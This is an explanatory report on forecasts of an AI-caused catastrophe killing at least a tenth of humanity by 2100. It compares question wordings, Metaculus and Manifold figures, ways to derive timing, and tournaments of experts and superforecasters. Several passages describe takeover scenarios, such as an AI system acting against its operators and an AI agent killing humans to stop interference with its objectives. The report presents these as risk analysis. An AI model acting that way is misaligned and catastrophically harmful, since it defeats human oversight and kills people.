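# The probability and timing of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100

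## What counts as an AI-caused catastrophe, and how to read a dated forecast of one

Forecasting panels and tournaments define an AI-caused catastrophe as an event, caused mainly by artificial intelligence, that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. With a world population of a little over eight billion, that would mean more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters ask how likely such a catastrophe is before 2100 and, if one does happen, when it would most likely come. Since 2018 they have put versions of these questions to users of forecasting websites, AI researchers, people with strong forecasting records and, more recently, AI models.

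Researchers who worry about such a catastrophe describe several ways AI could cause it. A highly capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended and kill people who could stop it. A small group might use AI to design a pathogen. A military might rely on AI to detect incoming missiles and launch its own in response to a false alarm. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, and published estimates range from a fraction of a percent to tens of percent. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they were answering questions about different events.

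One group of respondents is superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The label comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team gave the label to roughly the most accurate 2% of its participants. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting studies, describes superforecasters in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* as having a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". Most of the questions behind that record had answers within about a year, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

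### Where the ten percent comes from

The threshold of a tenth of humanity comes from research on global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of serious harm to civilization worldwide. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set it at the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population. The full definition, quoted by ScienceAlert, also includes events that "have a comparable impact". Sebastian Farquhar compared some past disasters with the threshold in HuffPost when the report came out. The 1918 flu falls short, having killed as many as one person in twenty, while the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer one in six. The threshold is sensible because it sits above any disaster in living memory and below the worst earlier ones. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) used the same threshold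 a few months later.

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, list other thresholds, including a 1999 definition that required the death of a quarter of humanity and a 2008 one that put the minimum somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. They call such thresholds arbitrary, which seems right, since nothing special happens at 10%. They care about the long-run course of civilization. On that view, a disaster that killed 5% of people and did permanent damage could be worse than one that killed 15% but left the survivors able to rebuild. They find more meaning in Baum and Handoh's definition of a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system.

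Resilience is a problem for forecasters because two honest judges could look at the same ruined world and disagree about whether the event had occurred. A death count can settle the question, which is presumably why Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, used one. In *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), Besiroglu asked whether the human population would fall by at least 10% in any five-year period by 2100, and companion questions covered the cause. The series dropped "comparable impact" and added the five-year window, which keeps a slow decline through low birth rates from counting.

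That wording refers to a fall in population, so births offset some of the deaths. In an ordinary year about 130 million people are born and about 60 million die. If births continued at that rate, a net fall of 800 million in five years would require some 1.45 billion deaths, about 1.15 billion more than usual. Births would probably collapse in a disaster of this size, which would reduce the difference, but the Metaculus threshold still requires more deaths than it appears to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a looser threshold. It presents results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP counts a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end of it, and ordinary mortality alone would kill between 3 and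 4% of them. Probably very few respondents to either question did this arithmetic.

### What "caused by AI" leaves open

The wording of the cause makes a bigger difference. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI "failure-mode", and its criteria require a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment" of AI systems. LEAP's respondents forecast a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) requires AI to be "the proximate cause". It introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models.

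These sound like the same thing. Applied to the routes above, a plain reading of each gives different verdicts:

| Case | Metaculus: "principally" | AIRO: "proximate cause" | LEAP: "directly caused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acts against its operators and kills | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person uses AI to make a weapon and releases it | Arguable | Probably not | Probably not |
| A nuclear war begins on an AI's false warning | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |

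Nobody would dispute that the rogue system counts, but the weapon is a harder case. If the attackers could not have built it without AI, the deployment of that AI is arguably the principal cause. Yet the title of the Metaculus question refers to a failure, and here the software did what its user wanted. In law, a "proximate cause" is one close enough to the harm to carry responsibility for it. Courts have often held that another person's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, at least where nobody could have foreseen it, which would make the attackers the proximate cause and the AI a tool.

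In the false-warning case, the AI failed, so the Metaculus title fits. But "directly" is hard to apply, because officers gave the order and warheads killed the people. "Proximate" could go either way, since an officer who launches because he trusts a false alarm doesn't break the causal chain as a murderer does. If the military had authorized the AI to launch on its own, all the wordings would probably cover the case.

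A paper on human extinction helps to explain why the verdicts come apart. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), ask of any risk how it starts, how it grows to global scale and how it reaches everyone. Their worked examples include close relatives of the cases in the table, though AI itself figures only in the last of these:

- Terrorists release an engineered pandemic. The origin is malicious, the harm grows by cascading from person to person, and people themselves carry it everywhere.
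- A false alarm triggers a nuclear war. The origin is an accident, a few people at the controls of a large arsenal supply the scale, and nuclear winter then spoils the habitat.
- An AI agent kills humans so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. Nobody saw the danger coming, and a deliberate actor, the AI, hunts down the survivors.

Only the AI agent is still acting at the end of the causal chain. In an AI version of the false alarm, the AI's part is over before the first missile is launched, and in an AI-assisted pandemic it is over before the pathogen is released. A reader tends to focus on the end of the chain when the wording is "directly caused", but to weigh the whole chain when it is "principally".

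There is evidence that respondents do not read their questions this closely. In LEAP's written rationales, forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that the technology is becoming so entangled with every path to disaster that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. That view is sensible but fits badly with the phrase "directly caused". Other panelists rejected it and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Panelists answering the same question were therefore, to some extent, forecasting different things.

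A forecast can depend heavily on whether "caused by AI" covers only loss of control or every route to catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. It puts the chance of a catastrophe at 9.1% through loss of control and 16.9% through every other route, for a total of 26%. These figures are one team's judgment and deserve no special trust, but anyone who shared that judgment would report about a third as much risk under the narrow reading as under the broad one.

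### Fifty deaths, a million deaths, everyone

California law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than 800 million deaths. SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced model could "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, so it covers the case that "directly caused" would probably exclude.

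Surveys have used thresholds in between. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy, and the specialists put 18 of 24 kinds of risk above 10%. Meeting any one of these conditions is enough, so the easiest one to meet sets the real threshold. A single severe hurricane, for example, can destroy $100 billion of property while killing a few hundred people or fewer. AIRO's smaller events also combine alternative conditions. One requires 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates each death with $2.2 million in damage, and the Forecasting Research Institute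 warns that forecasts of these events are not forecasts of deaths alone.

In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the same year. Journalists could accurately report either number as the experts' forecast of an AI disaster.

Forecasts of disasters above the 10% threshold usually concern the death of 95% of humanity or extinction. Every event that kills 95% of people within five years also kills 10%, so the larger disaster can never be more probable, but this doesn't tell us how much less probable it is. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would cut the population by 95% or more. In one snapshot, the median forecast was 45%, and the middle half of forecasters ranged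 from 13% to 86%. AI experts in a 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance to a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 3% to extinction from it, according to figures Rose Hadshar published with the Forecasting Research Institute. Their extinction estimate is a quarter of their catastrophe estimate, compared with the nearly half suggested by the Metaculus median for a 95% loss.

Two other terms do not fit on the scale. An AI takeover is a lasting loss of human control to AI systems. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. A takeover could be existential even if nobody died, and a disaster could kill a billion people without being existential if the survivors rebuilt. A researcher's "p(doom)" is their personal probability that AI leads to extinction or something about as bad. It therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the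 probability of the 10% event, unless the researcher also says how many people die and how fast.

### From cumulative probabilities to dates

Most forecasters state the risk as a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. To learn about timing one has to assume that the catastrophe does happen before 2100 and ask how the probability spreads over the years. The formula is a single division:

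share of the risk falling by date t = P(by t) ÷ P(by 2100)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Dividing each figure by 8% shows that 12.5% of the total risk falls by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 100% by 2100. Subtracting each share from the next puts 12.5% of the risk in the period to 2030, 37.5% between 2030 and 2050, and 50% between 2050 and 2100.

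| Period | Length | Probability added | Share of the risk | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 4 years | 1 point | 12.5% | 0.25 points |
| 2031–2050 | 20 years | 3 points | 37.5% | 0.15 points |
| 2051–2100 | 50 years | 4 points | 50% | 0.08 points |

This forecaster puts half of the risk after 2050, but considers the catastrophe about three times as likely in an average year before 2031 as in an average year after 2050. Someone could make the danger sound distant by quoting only the first figure, or close by quoting only the second.

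The median date is the date by which half of the forecast's total risk has accumulated, here the end of 2050. The forecaster's chance of a catastrophe by then is 4%, not 50%. Three cumulative figures are not enough to identify the most likely year. In the example, the average probability per year is highest in 2027–2030, but a single later year, such as 2034, could still be the most likely even though the average for 2031–2050 is lower.

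The hazard rate is the chance of the catastrophe in a given year, provided that it has not happened before. For the three periods it is about 0.25%, 0.15% and 0.085% a year, almost the same as the last column of the table, because in this example the catastrophe very probably has not happened before any given year. The two measures differ much more when the total risk is large. With a constant hazard of 2% a year from 2027 to 2100, for example, the chance that the catastrophe comes in 2027 is 2%, but the chance that it comes in 2100 is below 0.5%, because it has probably happened already. The total risk is 78% and the median date is 2051. An early most likely year therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster expects the danger to fade.

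A very small constant hazard is a useful baseline. It spreads the risk almost evenly over the 74 years, which puts the median date at the end of 2063. A forecaster who gives a low total probability and a much earlier median must think the danger is concentrated in the nearer decades.

Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) asks when the catastrophe will happen. In an early 2025 snapshot, a quarter of the probability fell before mid-2029, half before mid-2036 and three quarters before early 2051. These figures assume that a catastrophe happens this century, and the question doesn't cover how likely that is. If that chance were 8%, the chance of a catastrophe before mid-2029 would be 2%.

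Such distributions also become outdated as time passes. If the invented forecaster reaches the end of 2030 without a catastrophe and learns nothing else, the percentage point assigned to the period through 2030 drops out and about 7% remains. The median date then moves from the end of 2050 to early 2057. A forecast's median date can therefore move later without anyone having become more optimistic about AI.

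A one-year ambiguity in a forecast's end date matters when the date is near, but hardly at all when it is 2100. "By 2030" may mean by the start of that year or by its end, which is three or four years from the end of 2026. A 1% risk over three years is a third more risk per year than 1% over four.

Dividing the 2050 figure by the 2100 figure can also mislead when both are group medians. For example, one forecaster might give 0.1% by 2050 and 0.2% by 2100, a second 1% and 10%, and a third 18% and 20%. The group medians are 1% and 10%, which suggests that a tenth of the risk falls by 2050. But the forecasters' own shares are 50%, 10% and 90%, with a median of 50%. Published medians can therefore give a timing that only one member of the group, or none, believes in. Computing each person's ratio first and then taking the median avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this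 when it calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that LEAP's experts attribute to AI.

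## Forecasts by the public on Metaculus and Manifold

Anyone with an account can forecast an AI-caused catastrophe on Metaculus or on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. The two sites combine their users' forecasts differently, and neither method works as well for such a catastrophe as for an election.

On Metaculus, a user enters a probability and can change or withdraw it until the question closes. The headline figure is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In Metaculus' example, three forecasters enter 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if the lowest forecaster had entered 1%. Users stake nothing, but they earn accuracy scores once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares users to Wikipedia editors and reports that the pooled forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in a large 2023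 contest on events of the coming year.

Manifold's users trade shares for a play currency called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.14 mana means a 14% forecast. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* likens these prices to sports betting odds. Traders with more mana have more influence, and anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it if they live to collect their winnings.

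### The Ragnarök series

Tamay Besiroglu's Ragnarök questions have been open on Metaculus since October 2018. None of them covers the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe directly, so a reader has to multiply two answers:

P(AI-caused catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, if there is one)

The first factor comes from Besiroglu's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), and the second from the companion question on AI failures. A third question, on whether an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more, adds another factor.

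| | Early 2025 | Latest values, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | 33% | 35% |
| AI is the cause, if one happens | 40% | 25% |
| **AI-caused catastrophe** | **13.2%** | **8.75%** |
| It cuts the population by 95% or more | 50% | 30% |
| **AI-caused loss of 95%** | **6.6%** | **2.6%** |

Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In early 2025, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 14% to 52% on the first question and from 15% to 75% on the second. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges gives 2.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives 39%.

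The multiplication is rough for other reasons too. The first question had 413 forecasters and the second had 468, and they were not all the same people. A commenter on Besiroglu's figures also pointed out that a century could contain more than one catastrophe, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060. The second question asks for the cause of a single catastrophe, so the product probably misses some futures in which AI causes a later one.

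Nearly all of the change in the forecast since early 2025 comes from the probability that AI would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred. Metaculus' figure for this was 35% in October 2024, rose to 40% early the next year, fell to 25% by August 2025, and was still 25% in June 2026. Forecasters may have become less worried about AI, but newcomers could also have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind. The number of forecasters rose from 368 to 415 between October 2024 and August 2025, and recent forecasts carry more weight.

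### Why the track-record-weighted figures were lower

Until November 2024, Metaculus produced a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records. In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Tamay Besiroglu (2021) used the Metaculus Prediction to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from each cause, and later updated the estimates.

| Cause | June 2022 | September 2023 |
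|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| Other | 1.36% | 1.52% |
| Sum | 9.69% | 12.70% |

The weighted AI figure doubled in fifteen months but was still less than half of the 13.2% that the ordinary medians gave in early 2025. It was lower because the weighted chance of a catastrophe from any cause was far below the one-third chance in the ordinary forecast. AI's share of the risk was higher in the weighted forecast, at almost half of the September 2023 sum, compared with 40% in the ordinary forecast.

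The users with the best records may have been less worried about catastrophes in general. But Metaculus also "extremised" the weighted forecast, meaning that it moved probabilities further from 50%, because pooled forecasts tend to be too close to it. Both factors here are below 50%, so extremising lowers both, and their product falls by a larger proportion than either. Metaculus used a more elaborate formula, but squaring the odds shows how large the effect can be. Odds of 33 to 67 become about 20 to 80, odds of 40 to 60 become about 31 to 69, and the product drops from 13.2% to 6.0%. A correction of that size could produce the whole gap even if good and average forecasters held the same opinions.

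The correction seems to have made forecasts slightly more accurate overall, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (lower is better). By Metaculus' count, the weighted forecast scored 0.107 and the ordinary one 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 for the weighted forecast and 0.127 for the ordinary one across all questions, with larger differences in some categories, including AI. These results are a weak reason to prefer 6% to 13%, especially since a correction tuned on short-range questions may not work for one about 2100.

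### When the crowd expects it

The Metaculus question on the date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, has been open since June 2019. In October 2025 the median forecast from its 164 forecasters was April 2036, with the middle half of the probability between September 2029 and December 2051. Each quarter of the probability covers a longer period than the one before. The last column below is the yearly share multiplied by the 8.75% from the Ragnarök questions.

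| Period | Length | Share of the risk per year | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 – September 2029 | 3.9 years | 6.4% | 0.56 points |
| September 2029 – April 2036 | 6.6 years | 3.8% | 0.33 points |
| April 2036 – December 2051 | 15.7 years | 1.6% | 0.14 points |
| December 2051 – end of 2099 | 48 years | 0.5% | 0.05 points |

The years the crowd considers most likely are well before its median date. In early 2025, its probability curve peaked around 2027 to 2030, with a long tail towards 2100.

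Few people keep this forecast up to date, though. In December 2024 it had 161 forecasters and a median of June 2036. By mid-2025 there were still 161, and the median had moved by a month. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the ten months without a catastrophe alone should have moved the median roughly a year later, but it moved two months earlier. Most of the 161 probably never returned to the page, although a real increase in alarm could also explain the shift. Some old entries may even put probability on years that have already passed.

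The date for extinction is later. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) had a median of February 2046 from 71 forecasters. This question runs for two more centuries and so allows much later dates, which means the ten-year difference doesn't necessarily show that forecasters expect a decade between a first disaster and the end of humanity.

### Risk by the arrival date of AGI

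Much of the early risk seems to come from a belief that AGI will be more dangerous if it arrives soon. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) had these medians in November 2025:

| AGI arrives in | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

The question grew out of a post by the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*. Lifland's own estimates fell much more gently than the Metaculus median, from 60% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s to 45% if it arrives after 2060. Lifland's reasoning was mainly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The date hardly matters if alignment proves easy, but a later arrival helps if alignment takes years of hard technical work, because researchers have more time and the field can grow. Lifland was less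 sure that delay helps if safety also depends on governments and companies agreeing to slow down, since people who care less about the danger might lead a later race. The Metaculus median drops by more than two-thirds over the same span, so the typical forecaster there must think extra time reduces the risk much more than Lifland does.

These answers can be combined with a forecast of when AGI arrives. In June 2026, the 1,900 Metaculus forecasters on the first general AI system gave it a 25% chance of arriving before late March 2029, 50% before February 2033 and 75% before June 2041. Interpolating between those dates gives roughly a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, 41% in the 2030s and 29% later or never. Multiplying the risk for each period by the chance of arrival in that period gives 15 percentage points from the first, 11 from the second and at most 4 or 5 from the rest, or about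 31% in total.

That is three and a half times the 8.75% from the Ragnarök questions. Both forecasts could be right, because an existential catastrophe need not kill many people. But then more than 70% of the existential catastrophes in the forecast would have to kill no more than a tenth of humanity before 2100, and few people who fear AGI describe the danger that way. A simpler explanation is that the questions attracted different people, and that those who answer one about existential risk from AGI are more worried than average.

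### Bets that nobody can collect

In June 2026, Manifold's market on AI wiping out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. It had more participants than any of the Ragnarök questions, but its probability is harder to interpret. In early 2025, Manifold's markets on extinction by AI before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood between 12% and 13%, and one with a 2030 deadline stood at 13%. Taken literally, these probabilities imply almost no risk between 2030 and 2150.

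Traders have little reason to correct the price. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than the price suggests can't gain by holding YES to the end, because they would be dead if they won. Someone who thinks it is impossible can buy NO at 0.86 mana and receive one mana in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. The first problem pushes the price down and the second leaves it too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger. One reader, replying to Kendiukhov in *AI doom markets*, called such markets "mana-weighted polls", which seems a fair description.

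Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI very likely, tried to get around the problem with a market that closes before its deadline. It concerns extinction by 2030, but if humanity is still alive in 2027, Manifold cancels it and returns everyone's mana. Until then, a trader who buys YES at 10% and sees the price reach 15% can spend the gain, so pessimists can profit while they are alive. However, the market rewards traders for predicting other traders' opinions, and no fact about extinction ever settles the bet. Yudkowsky's was the 13% market for 2030, while a nearly identical one by another user, Martin Randall, stood at 5% at the same time. The difference may be because Yudkowsky's readers were more likely to find his market.

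Another approach is to bet on smaller disasters, which would leave many winning bettors alive to collect. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* proposed a series of markets with rising death tolls. Plagues, wars and financial crises roughly follow power laws, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor, so prices at the lower death tolls might indicate the probability of the highest. In Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, the lowest listed threshold, 100 deaths before 2040, stood at 78%.

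The method assumes that AI disasters would follow such a curve. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, arguing that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. On that view, the probability of smaller disasters is of little help in estimating the probability of the largest ones. Another user asked what would make the toll jump from nobody to everybody, and a user named Scrooge McDuck doubted that anyone has enough information to be so confident. Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and then stops unlikely, whereas the power-law view makes it more probable than extinction.

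The ladder has had too few traders to test either view. In early 2025, its 2029 market on AI killing at least 10,000 people stood at 56%, and the one on AI killing at least 1,000 stood at 55%. These prices are inconsistent, because any toll of at least 10,000 is also a toll of at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* had eight. Its prices implied a 78% chance before 2100, including 31 percentage points for the years after 2075. A single trader with a free starting balance could probably have changed these prices, so they are a poor comparison for the Metaculus date of 2036.

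Prices in busier markets have also been inconsistent with one another. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* noted that its price for extinction from any cause was lower than the price for extinction by AI alone with the same deadline. In an ordinary market, a trader could profit from the mismatch by buying the first and selling the second, but here the profit is small and takes years to arrive.

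### Does the scoring rule distort Metaculus?

Metaculus has a similar problem. One user remarked, half joking, that the best strategy on the extinction question is to enter the lowest possible probability, because a forecaster who turns out to be wrong will be dead and unable to lose points. Linch, a commenter on Besiroglu's figures, thought people took such remarks quite seriously and advised readers to rely more on other sources.

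A commenter called Pablo replied by estimating how likely the reward was ever to matter. He gave Metaculus a 6% chance of existing in 2100, a typical user a 1% chance of being alive then, and a user that old a 15% chance of still caring about the points. Together these give a chance of about one in ten thousand, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the reward. Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher. Pablo accepted that the distortion could be real on questions with nearer deadlines.

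His argument seems right about deliberate cheating, but if points due in 2100 are too remote to tempt anyone into lying, they are also too remote to make anyone think hard. Curiosity and public spirit may be enough to motivate a careful forecast, but they can't be relied on for regular updates. Forecasters also can't learn from mistakes that will come to light in 2100. Linch, as quoted in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, believed that a single comment had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%.

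The distortion should also be weaker in forecasts that a tenth of humanity will die than in forecasts of extinction, because most people would survive to see the question settled. The Metaculus median implies a 70% chance that, if an AI catastrophe happens, more than 5% of the population will survive it.

Contradictions between questions are harder to explain. *Is it so much to ask* compares a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100 with an implied 12.16% chance of losing 95% of the population, or 3.66% with the weighted forecasts. Both could be right, because a 95% loss would still leave about 400 million people. But then only about one in forty such collapses could end in extinction, or one in twelve on the weighted figures. Anyone who expects a hostile AI to hunt down the survivors would consider that share far too low.

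Medians also don't show how divided the forecasters are. On Metaculus, 44 forecasters answered *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. For the mean to be that high when half of them put the chance at 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 37%.

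## Tournaments between experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it paid superforecasters and experts to debate threats to humanity. This demanded more of participants than Metaculus, where a forecaster can enter a number and never return. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, although one of the institute's summaries swaps the two numbers.

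Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first wrote forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team to debate the forecasts. Finally, everyone read the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

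The organizers needed a way to reward forecasters before 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. So the institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions with answers in 2024 and 2030, and paid cash to participants who wrote the explanations their teammates voted most useful. On long-range questions, it also rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts.

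This method is called reciprocal scoring. A participant who expects the others to reason well should work out the right answer and assume that their answers will be close to it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. Forecasters rewarded for predicting each other were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a group with neither incentive. On a question about 2100, though, a participant could also score well just by knowing what people in the tournament usually think.

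### Two percent or twelve

The table shows the final median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe.

| By the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The experts in this table are only the AI specialists among the 80. There were probably a few dozen at most, since only 23 answered the exit survey. Experts from all fields put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 9%. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from nuclear war at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI.

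The size of the gap depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For 2030 the experts' figure is 35 times the superforecasters', but only a third of a percentage point higher. For 2100 it is about six times as high, a difference of almost ten points. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *#200*. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the damage to decide how much prevention is worth, while the difference in points matters to someone who wants to bring the risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

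The experts' greater pessimism did not extend to every risk. Both groups gave about a 0.004% chance that something beyond human control, such as an asteroid, would wipe out humanity by 2100. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their estimates reflect a general belief about how fragile civilization is as well as any opinion about AI.

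The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. According to Karger, the less worried participants expected regulation or technical limits to slow AI down, and trusted people not to use dangerous systems. The more worried ones expected people to hand over more control to AI as it improved.

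### Why the arguments moved so few people

Four months of paid debate changed little. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because news about AI safety could have reassured the experts. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the change may partly reflect who stayed.

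The format was partly to blame. Participants argued in comment threads about 59 questions. One recalled waiting more than a week for most replies and never getting to know teammates who were "mostly anonymous usernames". The quality of the discussion also varied. Another participant recalled a teammate who believed humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion got no further.

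Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more when their forecasts couldn't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

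The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts about the next few years and extreme ones about 2100, whether or not that belief is correct. The worried participants' mistake about other people's opinions is better evidence, because the organizers could check those opinions. But the superforecasters faced just as little risk of being embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, so the same explanation could apply to their low numbers.

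### Twenty-two people and two more months

In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before and had too little time to absorb it. The institute tested this objection with a smaller group in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction by AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom the organizers expected to give an existential catastrophe a probability above 10%.

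This time, each participant had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics read a set of essays on AI risk and could question specialists. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
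| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The skeptics had little to do with even the small shift among the concerned participants. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of those six credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. By the end, both sides could describe each other's arguments well, which is decent evidence against Alexander's explanation, at least for people willing to put in that much time.

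The organizers chose the groups for their disagreement, so the gap between the medians of 0.12% and 20% does not measure how divided informed people are in general. Some individual answers were also closer than the medians suggest. By the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars for a million years. The definition excluded an AI takeover that left most people alive and a disaster that killed half of humanity but left the rest to rebuild.

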